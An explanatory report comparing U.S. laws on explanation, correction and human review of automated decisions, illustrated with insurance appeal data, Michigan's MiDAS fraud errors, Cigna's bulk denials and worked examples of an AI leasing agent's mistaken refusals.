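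New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to have automated hiring and promotion tools independently audited for bias, and to give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using one. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion. An agent that rejects applicants by itself would probably be covered if it scores, classifies or recommends candidates, because it replaces the employer's discretion.

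### Appeals that states enacted or vetoed

Of the two 2026 laws compared here, only Colorado's ADMT Act gives people a real appeal. The National Law Review predicts that other states will copy both Colorado and Connecticut. Which model a state chooses will matter to rejected job applicants, because Connecticut's employment provisions require only notice.

Virginia nearly enacted a right to appeal in 2025. House Bill 2094 would have required businesses that used high-risk AI to give reasons for adverse decisions, let people correct their data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The bill was narrower than Colorado's law because it focused on AI that made decisions without meaningful human consideration, but it would probably have covered an agent that rejected tenants by itself. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden the AI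 industry and that existing laws protected consumers.

### The laws side by side

The table includes the Colorado ADMT Act and California's ADMT regulations for comparison. The exceptions are the main ones for each law.

| Law | Trigger | Explanation | Correction | Human reviewer | Deadline | Exceptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota privacy act | Request after profiling for a significant decision | Reasons and, if feasible, how to get a different result | Yes, with re-evaluation | Not required | 45 days, or up to 90 | Most duties of small businesses; employment | Attorney General |
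| Connecticut privacy act | Request after profiling for a significant automated decision | Reasons, if feasible | Yes; re-evaluation only for housing | Not required | 45 days, or up to 90 | Nonprofits, insurers, many banks, job applicants | Attorney General |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Use of covered technology in an employment decision | Notice before the decision | None | None | Notice before the decision | Trade secrets; scheduling; productivity monitoring | Attorney General |
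| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Profiling for a significant decision | Notice of the logic and the human's role | Yes, without re-evaluation | Not required, but a human can defeat the opt-out | Opt-out as soon as feasible | Employees and job applicants | Attorney General and district attorneys |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Use of AI in an employment decision | Notice of use | None | None | None for a review | Decisions outside employment | Department of Human Rights; courts |
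| New York City Local Law 144 (city law) | Use of a covered hiring or promotion tool | Notice of use | None | None | Notice 10 business days before use | Tools with only a minor part in the decision | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| Colorado ADMT Act | Adverse outcome | Within 30 days | Yes | Required on request where commercially reasonable | None in the statute for the review | Fraud prevention; most health care organisations | Attorney General |
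| California ADMT regulations | Use of ADMT for a significant decision | Before use, and on request | General privacy right | Required if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | 45 days, or up to 90 | Some hiring, admissions and work allocation tools | California Privacy Protection Agency and Attorney General |

### What a deployer of agents would have to build

If the property company expanded into all these states and used one agent to choose tenants and another to hire staff, its systems would have to identify where the person lives, where the apartment or job is, and what kind of decision is involved before either agent opened a file. Minnesota and Connecticut, like California, protect only their own residents.

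The systems then have to check that the right notice has gone out and that the person hasn't opted out. For hiring in New York City, the company can post the notice on its careers page ten business days before it starts using the agent. Connecticut's employment notice has to reach the applicant before the decision, so from October 2027 the company should prevent the agent from rejecting any applicant until company records show that the notice was sent to them. For opt-outs, the company needs employees to take over the files and a way to stop the agent on a single file, as in California.

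The agent should save, as it works, what it read, where each item came from, what it concluded and which conclusions it later relied on. The company can't give a Minnesota applicant the true reason for a refusal without this record, and a Colorado reviewer would need much of the same information. Minnesota requires businesses to keep records of internal appeals for at least 24 months. Keeping all records for the three years that Colorado's ADMT Act requires would be simpler than sorting them by state.

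The company also needs a way to correct an item and repeat the decision. It should keep the version of the agent that made the first decision, or at least record what has changed since, because an updated agent might reach a different result even with the same data. The company also has to correct the agent's memory and saved summaries, or the agent could find the old eviction there and refuse the applicant again.

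Human review is the part the company could most easily limit to certain states. It could send requests from Colorado, and appeals from California if it offers them, to a trained employee and let the agent re-evaluate requests from Minnesota and Connecticut. The company would then treat two applicants with the same wrong eviction record differently because one applied in Denver and the other in Minneapolis. A single queue with a human reviewer would cost more per request, but the company would maintain only one procedure, and the reviewer could notice when the agent made the same mistake in several states.

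## Whether people request review, and whether reviewers correct errors

Nobody has yet used the new rights in Colorado or California, because businesses don't have to comply until 1 January 2027. The available evidence comes from older systems, mainly health insurance appeals and a Michigan programme that wrongly accused people of fraud, and from research on how people use advice from software. It covers two problems. People may not ask for a review, and when they do, the reviewer may not correct the mistake.

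### How many people appeal

Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval before certain treatments, such as chemotherapy. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Only 11.5% of the refusals led to an appeal, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

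People appeal much less often when they have already had the treatment and the dispute is about who pays. On HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance, insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. Members appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its published counts give 63%. By either figure, roughly a third of these appeals succeeded, compared with four-fifths in Medicare Advantage.

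Some people who did not appeal a marketplace denial pursued payment another way. A quarter of the denial reasons insurers reported were administrative, such as missing information or a duplicate claim. A doctor's office can often fix such a problem by sending a new claim, but the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one.

Many people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey, KFF found that 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure. Among marketplace members, only 34% knew about this right. Awareness may be higher in Colorado, because the explanation that follows an adverse outcome must tell people about their right to a review.

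In other respects, a rejected tenant is in a weaker position than a patient. A patient's doctor has usually ordered the treatment and can supply medical records, while a tenant rarely has professional help. A patient may also still need the treatment months later, but a tenant who has found another apartment has little reason to continue. Neither 0.3% nor 11.5% is therefore a forecast for Colorado. Rates also vary between companies. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers, the share of refusals that were appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health.

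The KFF figures also don't separate refusals that software produced from those that people made, so they show how an appeal process works but not how often software is wrong.

### What a reversal rate leaves out

Insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be different because the people who appealed may not have had typical cases. They may have had stronger evidence, more serious illnesses or more help from their doctors.

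The share of all refusals that an appeal would have reversed is made up of two groups:

share reversible = (share appealed × reversal rate) + (share not appealed × unknown rate)

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, this gives 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *u*, where *u* is the proportion of the other refusals that would have been reversed on appeal. The total ranges from 9.3% if none of them would have been reversed to 97.8% if all of them would have been. The appeal figures alone can't narrow this range.

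A low appeal rate doesn't reliably mean that only people with strong cases appealed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, people appealed 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and supplies in 2022, and 63.9% of those appeals succeeded. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of refusals, and 26.3% of those appeals succeeded. These results fit the idea that fewer appeals mean stronger ones. But among large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0%.

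A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed. In that case, the patient still waited for treatment, but the appeal succeeded because the insurer now had the document, and the second reviewer wasn't necessarily better than the first.

The same problem would affect a landlord's figures. Suppose the leasing agent refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them by mistake, and 115 people ask for a review. If the wrongly refused applicants are no more likely to ask than the others, the reviewer will see about 12 of the 100 mistakes. If they are five times as likely to ask, the reviewer will see about 41, so even a reviewer who corrected every mistake they saw would leave about 59 people wrongly refused.

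A company could estimate how many errors it was missing by having a reviewer examine a random sample of uncontested refusals. Colorado's right to review and California's human appeal exception don't require this, because both begin with a request from the person affected.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had to check decisions on a much larger scale, including those nobody had appealed. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to identify fraud by claimants and assess penalties. The agency later set out to re-examine roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The program had decided more than 20,000 of these cases and had identified about 28,000 others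 in which staff took some part.

Michigan charged people penalties of four times the amount in dispute, and many owed tens of thousands of dollars, Government Technology reported. The state collected the money by taking part of their wages and seizing their tax refunds.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that when the state reviewed some of the cases, it found the system had been wrong 93% of the time. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to determinations by the computer system. The rate doesn't show how often the agency was wrong when staff took part, though the agency had enough doubt about those cases to review them too.

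The problem had already shown up in appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), citing a February 2016 state audit, reports that the finding of fraud survived in only 8% of appeals and gives the error rate as 92%. In this case, the reversal rate among people who appealed was close to the error rate among the computer's decisions that the state reviewed, but the state could establish that only by examining the decisions themselves.

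Many people had little chance to appeal. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a second audit, in April 2016, found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The audit also found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Someone who first learns of an accusation when the agency takes money from their wages may already have missed the deadline.

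Successful appeals also failed to stop the system quickly. Government Technology reported that records showed officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before August 2015. The agency eventually required trained staff, rather than the computer alone, to decide fraud cases, but it kept using MiDAS.

Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, seven years after the automated decisions had ended. Going to court could therefore bring compensation that an ordinary appeal could not, but only after people had lived with the consequences for years.

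MiDAS shows how quickly software can make mistakes, and how many. Its 93% error rate doesn't predict how often AI agents will err, because they work differently and may make different mistakes from one case to the next. MiDAS is also a weaker legal comparison, because a state agency ran it and Colorado's Department of Law takes the view that the ADMT Act does not apply to state agencies.

### Cigna's bulk denials

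A named human decision-maker doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered the case. Many states require a company doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors could nominally meet this requirement without opening the patient's file, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

The system, called PXDX, checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match, the system flagged it for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

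Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approved claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It said the claim that its doctors could reject cases without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to give further details. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

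That last point is fair, but the patient could still have to pay the bill. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, also contradicted Cigna's account of the reviews. He said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX cases. He defended this as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, because reviewing each one by hand would require many more doctors.

The system was attractive to Cigna partly because bulk denials removed most of the cost of refusing a claim. An ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would reject more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

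Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. With so few appeals, an insurer can save money on wrong denials even if it corrects every one that a patient contests. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not help develop the system, described the logic as "deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal". A landlord needs tenants, so it has less to gain from this approach. But when an AI agent screens many more applicants than there are apartments, a mistaken refusal may cost the landlord almost nothing.

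One patient's appeal also shows that a longer review can fail. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, challenged Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previous deficiency, although doctors would normally find one with a blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

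The investigation led Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers to write to Cigna that, if its reversal rate resembled the roughly 80% in Medicare Advantage, patients were probably paying for care that their insurance should cover, ProPublica reported. Her concern was reasonable, but the comparison is uncertain because Cigna's cases involved small bills after treatment and the Medicare Advantage rate covers only appealed refusals. Two Cigna members also sued the company, alleging that it had failed to conduct a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims, according to The Hospitalist.

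### A hiring experiment with biased advice

Cigna's doctors had only seconds for each claim and, according to former employees, did not have the file in front of them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which participants had several minutes and could read the evidence. They screened job applicants with the help of recommendations that favoured some races over others.

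The researchers analysed decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were equally well qualified. Including a fifth, clearly unqualified candidate helped hide the study's purpose and showed whether participants were paying attention.

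Each participant did this four times, first without AI recommendations and then with a neutral set, a moderately biased set and a severely biased set, in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations, basing the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. The severely biased set recommended candidates from only one racial group.

Since participants had to choose three people, anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the majority was white. Their estimates for eight well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, were:

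| AI recommendations | Probability of choosing mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 75% |
| Severely favouring white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favouring other candidates | 25% |
| Severely favouring other candidates | 9% |

Participants resisted severe bias slightly, but their choices under moderate bias did not differ significantly from the recommendations. The results for eight low-paid jobs were similar. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices to match them. In an exploratory analysis, previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

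The experiment probably made it easy to follow the AI. All four candidates were equally good, so accepting the recommendation did not mean choosing a worse one. Participants also had to favour one group even without advice. People might resist more if the AI recommended someone obviously unsuitable. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that other studies conflict on whether people increase or reduce the bias in software's advice.

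Each participant also saw only one moderately biased set, so they could hardly tell whether the AI favoured a racial group or had a good reason for its choices. A reviewer who handles a single appeal has the same difficulty, because this kind of bias may become visible only after many decisions.

An appeal is easier in another respect, because the person affected can object and supply new evidence. No candidate in the experiment did either, so the task was more like making the original decision than reviewing it afterward. The applicant whom the leasing agent confused with somebody else can point to the wrong date of birth, but a rejected candidate who suspects racial bias usually has no comparable evidence.

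The researchers also tested whether bias fell when participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and ideas, before screening the résumés. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when people took the test first. The evidence in the paper itself is weaker. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. An employer should not rely on such a test alone to fix its reviews.

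### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan had already argued that lawmakers expect more of human reviewers than people can deliver. Green examined 41 policy documents, 23 of which were laws or proposed laws. Some restricted decisions based "solely" on automation. Others required a person to have discretion to override the software, or called for "meaningful" human oversight.

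Green finds the restrictions on solely automated decisions the easiest to avoid, because a token human approval is enough. Even people with real discretion often accept software's mistakes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

People also override software when they shouldn't. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Their discretion also introduced new bias, because they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

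Under policies that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers are usually supposed to have the authority to override decisions, understand the software and consider all relevant information. Green argues that this authority is useful only if reviewers override the right decisions. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias can persist even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the output.

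Green also concludes from this that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty system seem safe enough to use, and can shift blame from the managers who chose the system to the employees who operate it. In Michigan, for example, a clerk could have taken the blame for approving a false fraud finding that came from the agency's data.

Green separately objects to reviews that begin only after a decision, because the injured person has to request them. Many people lack the knowledge or means to do so, and the harm can continue while they wait. The insurance figures and the notice failures in Michigan support this part of the argument. Green also doubts that the reviewer will improve the decision, for the reasons above.

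This second doubt is less convincing when a reviewer can check the fact in question, as a leasing clerk can with a date of birth. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a judge can't check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage also shows that reviewers don't always defer to an earlier decision, though it doesn't show that all their reversals were right.

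Green proposes that before a government agency uses a system, it should have to explain in writing why the software suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. Green notes that much of the analysis also applies outside government. A similar rule for private companies could require a landlord to test whether its clerks notice false eviction records before it lets an AI agent reject any applicants.

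*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) calls for additional impact assessments. Colorado's new Act, by contrast, leaves out the annual impact assessment.

### What helps a reviewer

There is less evidence of good reviews than of poor ones. Green cites one good example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. This suggests that automation bias, though common, is not inevitable, even in difficult decisions.

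New evidence from the affected person probably helps too, because it gives the reviewer something specific to check. This may be one reason so many Medicare Advantage appeals succeed. But an applicant can supply the right document only if the explanation identifies the mistake. The applicant in the Denver example could not learn from the words "rental history" that the agent had found somebody else's eviction.

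An independent reviewer may also help. Van Terheyden won only when his case went to a reviewer outside Cigna, though one case isn't enough to show that outside reviewers are generally more accurate. Marketplace members took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer in 2024, but KFF could not calculate how often they won because the government withholds small numbers from the published data.

Studies of explanations have mixed results. Green emphasises those in which explanations failed or made people too trusting. Wilson and colleagues cite other studies, including some in which explanations were more valuable for difficult tasks and some in which people overrelied on AI less often when a task was easy. An explanation might therefore be more useful to a reviewer if it leads to a fact they can verify, such as the court file number, than if it describes generally how the agent evaluates tenants.

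In the hiring experiment, participants chose white and other candidates about equally when they had no recommendation, which gives some support for having reviewers form their own view before they see the output. The researchers did not test whether people would keep to an earlier choice after seeing a biased recommendation, so forming a view first is a reasonable but unproven precaution.

Removing bias from the software's recommendations helps more directly, because the employer doesn't have to depend on each manager to notice it. Participants with neutral recommendations also chose the groups about equally.

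### What Colorado's ban on defaulting can fix

Colorado's standard forbids reviewers to default to the system's output, a rule aimed at automation bias. It applies most clearly to the kind of review former Cigna employees described. Someone who clicks through 50 cases in ten seconds has not considered any primary evidence or formed their own view. Colorado's Act exempts most health insurers, but a landlord or employer that handled requests this way would break the rule.

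The ban is harder to apply to a reviewer who behaves like the participants in the hiring experiment, who could read every résumé and were free to reject the recommendations. Such a reviewer could sincerely deny having defaulted. Green's evidence also suggests that telling people to check an output will not reliably stop it from influencing them. The requirement to consider primary evidence may help more, because it directs the reviewer to a source that could contradict the agent's output.

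The ban on defaulting to the output doesn't address harmful overrides. A reviewer might reject a correct recommendation because of prejudice against the applicant, as some judges appear to have done with defendants. In a Colorado review, for example, a reviewer could replace an AI agent's offer of an apartment on worse terms with a refusal. The reviewer would not have defaulted to the output, though Colorado's anti-discrimination law might apply.

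The ban also does not help people who never request review, so a company can comply with it in every review and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

Enforcing the ban will also be difficult. A reviewer who agrees with an agent 95% of the time may be deferring to it, or the agent may usually be right. The length of each review helps expose the worst cases, but people in the hiring experiment followed biased advice even when they had minutes to think. A better test would be to give reviewers practice refusals that contain known mistakes, such as a court file with the wrong date of birth. If reviewers confirm most of them, the company has good reason to doubt its real reviews.

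## What an agent has already done by the time review begins

Even a careful reviewer cannot undo effects that have become irreversible by the time the request for review arrives. In Colorado, the request may arrive weeks after the decision, while an AI agent can act on its own refusal within minutes.

### Two timelines for one apartment

The table follows the Denver applicant whom the leasing agent refused because of somebody else's eviction. It assumes the company uses all the time it has and the applicant takes ten days to request a review. The review dates use the August draft's periods of 10 and 45 days. The adopted rules may set different periods, so the last two dates are only illustrative.

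| Day | The applicant's case | The apartment and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A refusal arrives by email | The agent offers the apartment to the next person within minutes |
| 1 | The applicant doesn't know the reason | The next person signs the lease |
| 30 | Last day for the company to send its explanation | The agent has decided a month of other applications |
| 40 | The applicant asks for a review | The agent is still deciding applications the same way |
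| 50 | Last day to acknowledge the request (August draft) | No change |
| 85 | Last day to finish the review (August draft) | The new tenant has held the lease for 12 weeks |

The company controls 75 of these 85 days. It could send the explanation with the refusal and finish the review within a week, so an applicant who asked for a review the next day would have an answer by day 8. Somebody else signed the lease on day 1, so a faster process would not save the apartment for this applicant, but it could reduce the number of other people the agent wrongly refuses before the review ends.

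### How many wrong refusals build up

All the figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose an agent handles 400 applications a day, refuses half of them, and is wrong in 4% of its refusals. That volume is too high for the Denver company but could suit an agent that many landlords share. The agent then wrongly refuses 8 people a day, and by day 85, when the first review ends, the total is:

400 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 85 = 680 wrong refusals

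If 10% of these people ask for a review and 80% of them succeed, reviewers reverse about 54 refusals:

680 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 54.4

The other 626 people stay wrongly refused. If every case takes the full 85 days, only the people refused on the first day will have an answer by day 85, and the last of the 54 reversals will come around day 170. By then, the agent will have wrongly refused another 680 people, unless somebody has corrected it.

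The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Wrong refusals before the first review ends | Reversed | Not reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 680 | 54 | 626 |
| The company explains on day 0 instead of day 30 | 440 | 35 | 405 |
| A review takes 10 days instead of 45 | 400 | 32 | 368 |
| 1% of refusals are wrong instead of 4% | 170 | 14 | 156 |
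| 30% of wrongly refused people ask instead of 10% | 680 | 163 | 517 |
| All of those who ask succeed instead of 80% | 680 | 68 | 612 |
| The agent handles 40 applications a day instead of 400 | 68 | 5 | 63 |

Faster explanations and reviews reduce the number of people whom the agent wrongly refuses before the first review result, but reviewers still reverse only 8% of those refusals. Perfect reviewers would help 14 more people than reviewers who are right 80% of the time. Tripling the share of people who ask for a review would help 109 more. Reducing the agent's error rate to 1% would spare 510 people a wrong refusal.

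The 10% is close to the share of refusals that Medicare Advantage members appealed in 2024. If people appealed at the 0.3% rate in the federal insurance marketplace, reviewers would reverse only one or two of the 680 refusals.

People the agent correctly refused can also ask for a review. If 10% of the 200 people refused each day asked for one, the landlords would have 20 reviews a day, and only about one in 25 would concern a wrong refusal. At an hour each, the reviews would occupy two or three full-time employees. A reviewer who has correctly confirmed 24 refusals may also expect the next one to be right.

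Companies need time to set up a review function. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, told Colorado's Department of Law that companies could not responsibly create one "in a matter of weeks". It said they would need qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and record keeping, and asked for nine to twelve months without enforcement after the final rules. Lenders benefit from a delay, but the list is realistic. If companies start using agents before their reviewers are ready, the earliest review requests will take the longest, when nobody yet knows what the agent gets wrong.

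### When the apartment is gone

A reviewer can reverse the company's refusal but can't cancel the new tenant's lease. The reviewer could still approve the applicant for the next similar apartment, remove the eviction from the company's files and, if the company allows it, refund the application fee.

Section 6-1-1705 of Colorado's Act requires the company to reconsider its decision. It doesn't mention offering a comparable apartment or compensating an applicant who has paid for a hotel or signed a more expensive lease elsewhere. A company could also comply without letting the reviewer hold an apartment open or spend money.

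How much a late approval helps the applicant therefore depends partly on how many apartments the landlord has. A company with several thousand will probably have a similar one available within weeks, while a landlord with a dozen may have nothing to offer for a year.

Even when a company can easily change its own decision, the consequences elsewhere may be permanent, depending on what the person needed the decision for. A lender can approve a mortgage on day 85, but the borrower may have already lost the house. A bank can reopen an account, but it can't undo the late fee a landlord charged because the rent didn't arrive.

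An agent can cause some of those consequences itself. Suppose the leasing agent emailed the applicant's guarantor to ask about the eviction. A reviewer can send a correction, but the guarantor may already have withdrawn.

The August draft's presumption in favour of a review covered severe and irreversible denials, where a reviewer can restore the least. A review still has some use in those cases, because without one the company would keep the false record and its agent could refuse the same person again.

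### When the agent repeats a mistake

The 680 people in the calculation might have been affected by unrelated errors or all by the same one. For example, an agent might match eviction records to applicants by name alone. Among ten leasing clerks, a few would probably check the date of birth, and one might mention the problem to the others. An agent without instructions to check can repeat the mistake with every common name.

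The applicants can't see the pattern, because each knows only about their own refusal. Reviewers may miss it too. In the calculation, the landlords receive a request from a wrongly refused person on about four days out of five. If three reviewers share the work equally, each sees such a case only about once every four days. They could easily mistake each one for an isolated error with a court record, especially if they never discuss their cases with each other.

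Some faults begin with an update. Colorado's Act requires a developer to tell deployers about material updates to covered technology "within a reasonable time". Public release notes are enough if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. A landlord that knows the date of an update can check whether refusals rose afterwards. But a landlord that builds its own agent on a general-purpose model may receive neither documentation nor notice of updates.

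Updates also make the review harder, because the company may have changed the agent several times by day 85. A reviewer who tests the current version could find that it checks dates of birth and conclude that the refusal must have had another cause. The Act lets the applicant ask for the version number, but this would help the reviewer only if the company can still run that version.

The 2024 Colorado Act would have given companies more reason to look for such faults before anyone complained. According to Jones Walker, it gave companies a defence against enforcement if they followed a recognised risk management framework and had found and fixed violations through user feedback, internal review or red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The new Act has no such defence.

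The state may not be able to intervene quickly either. The new Act's duties concern notices, records, corrections and reviews, so a mistaken refusal doesn't appear to violate it by itself. The Attorney General can act if a landlord fails to send explanations, but through 2030 must generally give the landlord 60 days to fix the violation first, according to Barnes & Thornburg. At 8 wrong refusals a day, another 480 people could lose an apartment in that time.

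Under section 6-1-1705, the right to human review belongs to the person who requests it, so a reviewer who corrects one person's refusal has no duty under that section to reopen similar cases. The reviewer can still report the fault to whoever runs the agent, and the sooner they do, the fewer people the agent will wrongly refuse.

### When one agent relies on another

The incorrect eviction record might have passed through several agents. Suppose a screening firm's agent searches court records and reports an eviction under the applicant's name. The leasing agent reads the report, refuses the application, and records the refusal in a database that landlords share. A second landlord's agent then treats that entry as a reason to refuse the same person. The applicant has now lost two apartments, although only the first agent malfunctioned.

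Each landlord made its own decision, so the applicant could ask both landlords for a review, but would probably have to dispute the screening firm's report under federal law.

The applicant first has to learn that the first refusal led to the second. The August draft would have required a company to describe the role of "other ADMT or similar systems" in its decision, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act*. If the adopted rules include this requirement, the second landlord should have to mention the database entry, provided the landlord knows it came from such a system. But a landlord can't tell from an entry that reads only "application refused" whether a clerk or an agent made the decision.

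Under the statute, the second landlord must identify the sources of the personal data on request, but only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information. The definition of a developer excludes a company whose component became part of covered technology without its actual knowledge. An AI agent that chooses tools while it works might find a public record search on the web and use the results to judge applicants without the company behind the search knowing. That company would then have no duty to explain to the landlord how reliable its results are.

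A reviewer at the first landlord can reverse that landlord's refusal, correct its files and remove or correct its entry in the shared database, but can't make the second landlord reconsider. If the second refusal came on day 5 and that landlord also took the full 85 days, its review would end on day 90. The first review would end on day 85, leaving the second reviewer five days to consider the result, but the applicant would probably have to send it.

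A written result with reasons is therefore useful beyond the company that issues it. If one landlord checks the date of birth and finds that the eviction was somebody else's, the applicant can show the next landlord that written finding as good evidence. A short email saying that the landlord has "updated the application" would be much weaker evidence.

Chains of decisions within one company are easier to repair. If the leasing agent passed its conclusion to another agent that sets deposits, the reviewer has authority over both decisions or can ask a colleague who does. But the reviewer has to know that the second agent received the conclusion. Otherwise, the applicant might get the apartment on appeal and still have to pay twice the usual deposit because of the same eviction.

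### When the records don't show the reason

A log of an agent's actions may not include the reasons for them. The leasing agent's log might show that it ordered a report at 9:02, opened a court record at 9:03 and sent a refusal at 9:04. It might not show whether the eviction, the applicant's income or something else led to the refusal.

If the agent runs on a language model, the reason it gives a reviewer on day 60 is new text generated from the log, so it may sound convincing without being the true cause. A better test is to run the agent again several times on the same file, with and without the eviction. If it refuses every time with the eviction and approves every time without it, the eviction probably mattered. If the results vary, the reviewer has learned that the agent is inconsistent but still doesn't know why it refused the first time.

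Colorado's Act doesn't expressly require a record of each step an agent took. For the review itself, according to Seyfarth, the August draft required the company to document the reviewer's qualifications, the evidence considered, the result and a written justification. A company could therefore have a better record of how its employee checked the refusal than of how its agent reached it.

The duty to explain the outcome could fill part of this gap. According to the National Law Review, the October draft required the company to identify any factor that automatically disqualified the applicant and, if information was incomplete, to say what was missing. A landlord that refuses everyone with a recent eviction would have to disclose that rule, and the applicant would know what to dispute. To disclose it accurately, the landlord would need the agent to record the rule when applying it.

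Contestability's *Making review rights usable* presents a comment on the Colorado rules by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas. Thornhill argues that people who are invited to appeal must also be able to identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. The comment also proposes keeping records of what reviewers considered. These records would help a regulator distinguish a reviewer who read the court file from one who read only the agent's summary. They would help the applicant less if the agent's reasons were missing, because the reviewer could not check those reasons against the evidence.

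Without the agent's reasons, a reviewer can still read the application, the court file and the references and make a fresh decision. This may be the best kind of review for the applicant. But if the company can no longer identify the principal factors behind the agent's output, it might reach the right decision and still fail to provide the review that the statute describes. It also could not find other people whom the agent refused for the same reason.

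### The case for reviewing decisions afterwards

Many refusals are easy to reverse. A bank that wrongly refuses a credit card can issue one later, and most applicants lose only time. Requiring a person to approve every refusal in advance would delay thousands of correct decisions to prevent a few mistakes that the bank could fix within a week. This argument is strong for credit cards but much weaker for a particular apartment or job.

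Human decisions also take effect before an appeal. A leasing clerk who refuses an applicant on Monday may rent the apartment to someone else by Wednesday, and few people would expect the landlord to keep it empty in case of a complaint. Clerks who handled the same 400 applications with the same 4% error rate would also wrongly refuse 680 people in 85 days.

An agent might be more accurate than the clerks. If 2% of its refusals were wrong, it would wrongly refuse 340 people in that time. Even without any reviews, that is fewer than the 626 people who would still be wrongly refused after reviews corrected some of the clerks' mistakes. A landlord that cares about mistaken refusals could reasonably prefer the agent, but it would have to measure both error rates, including among people who never complained. The average could also hide a fault that affects one group of applicants much more than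 others, such as people with common surnames.

An agent could also speed up the review by fetching the court file, comparing the dates of birth and giving the reviewer both documents within minutes of a request. A review that would otherwise take an hour might then take ten minutes, so a landlord could offer many more of them.

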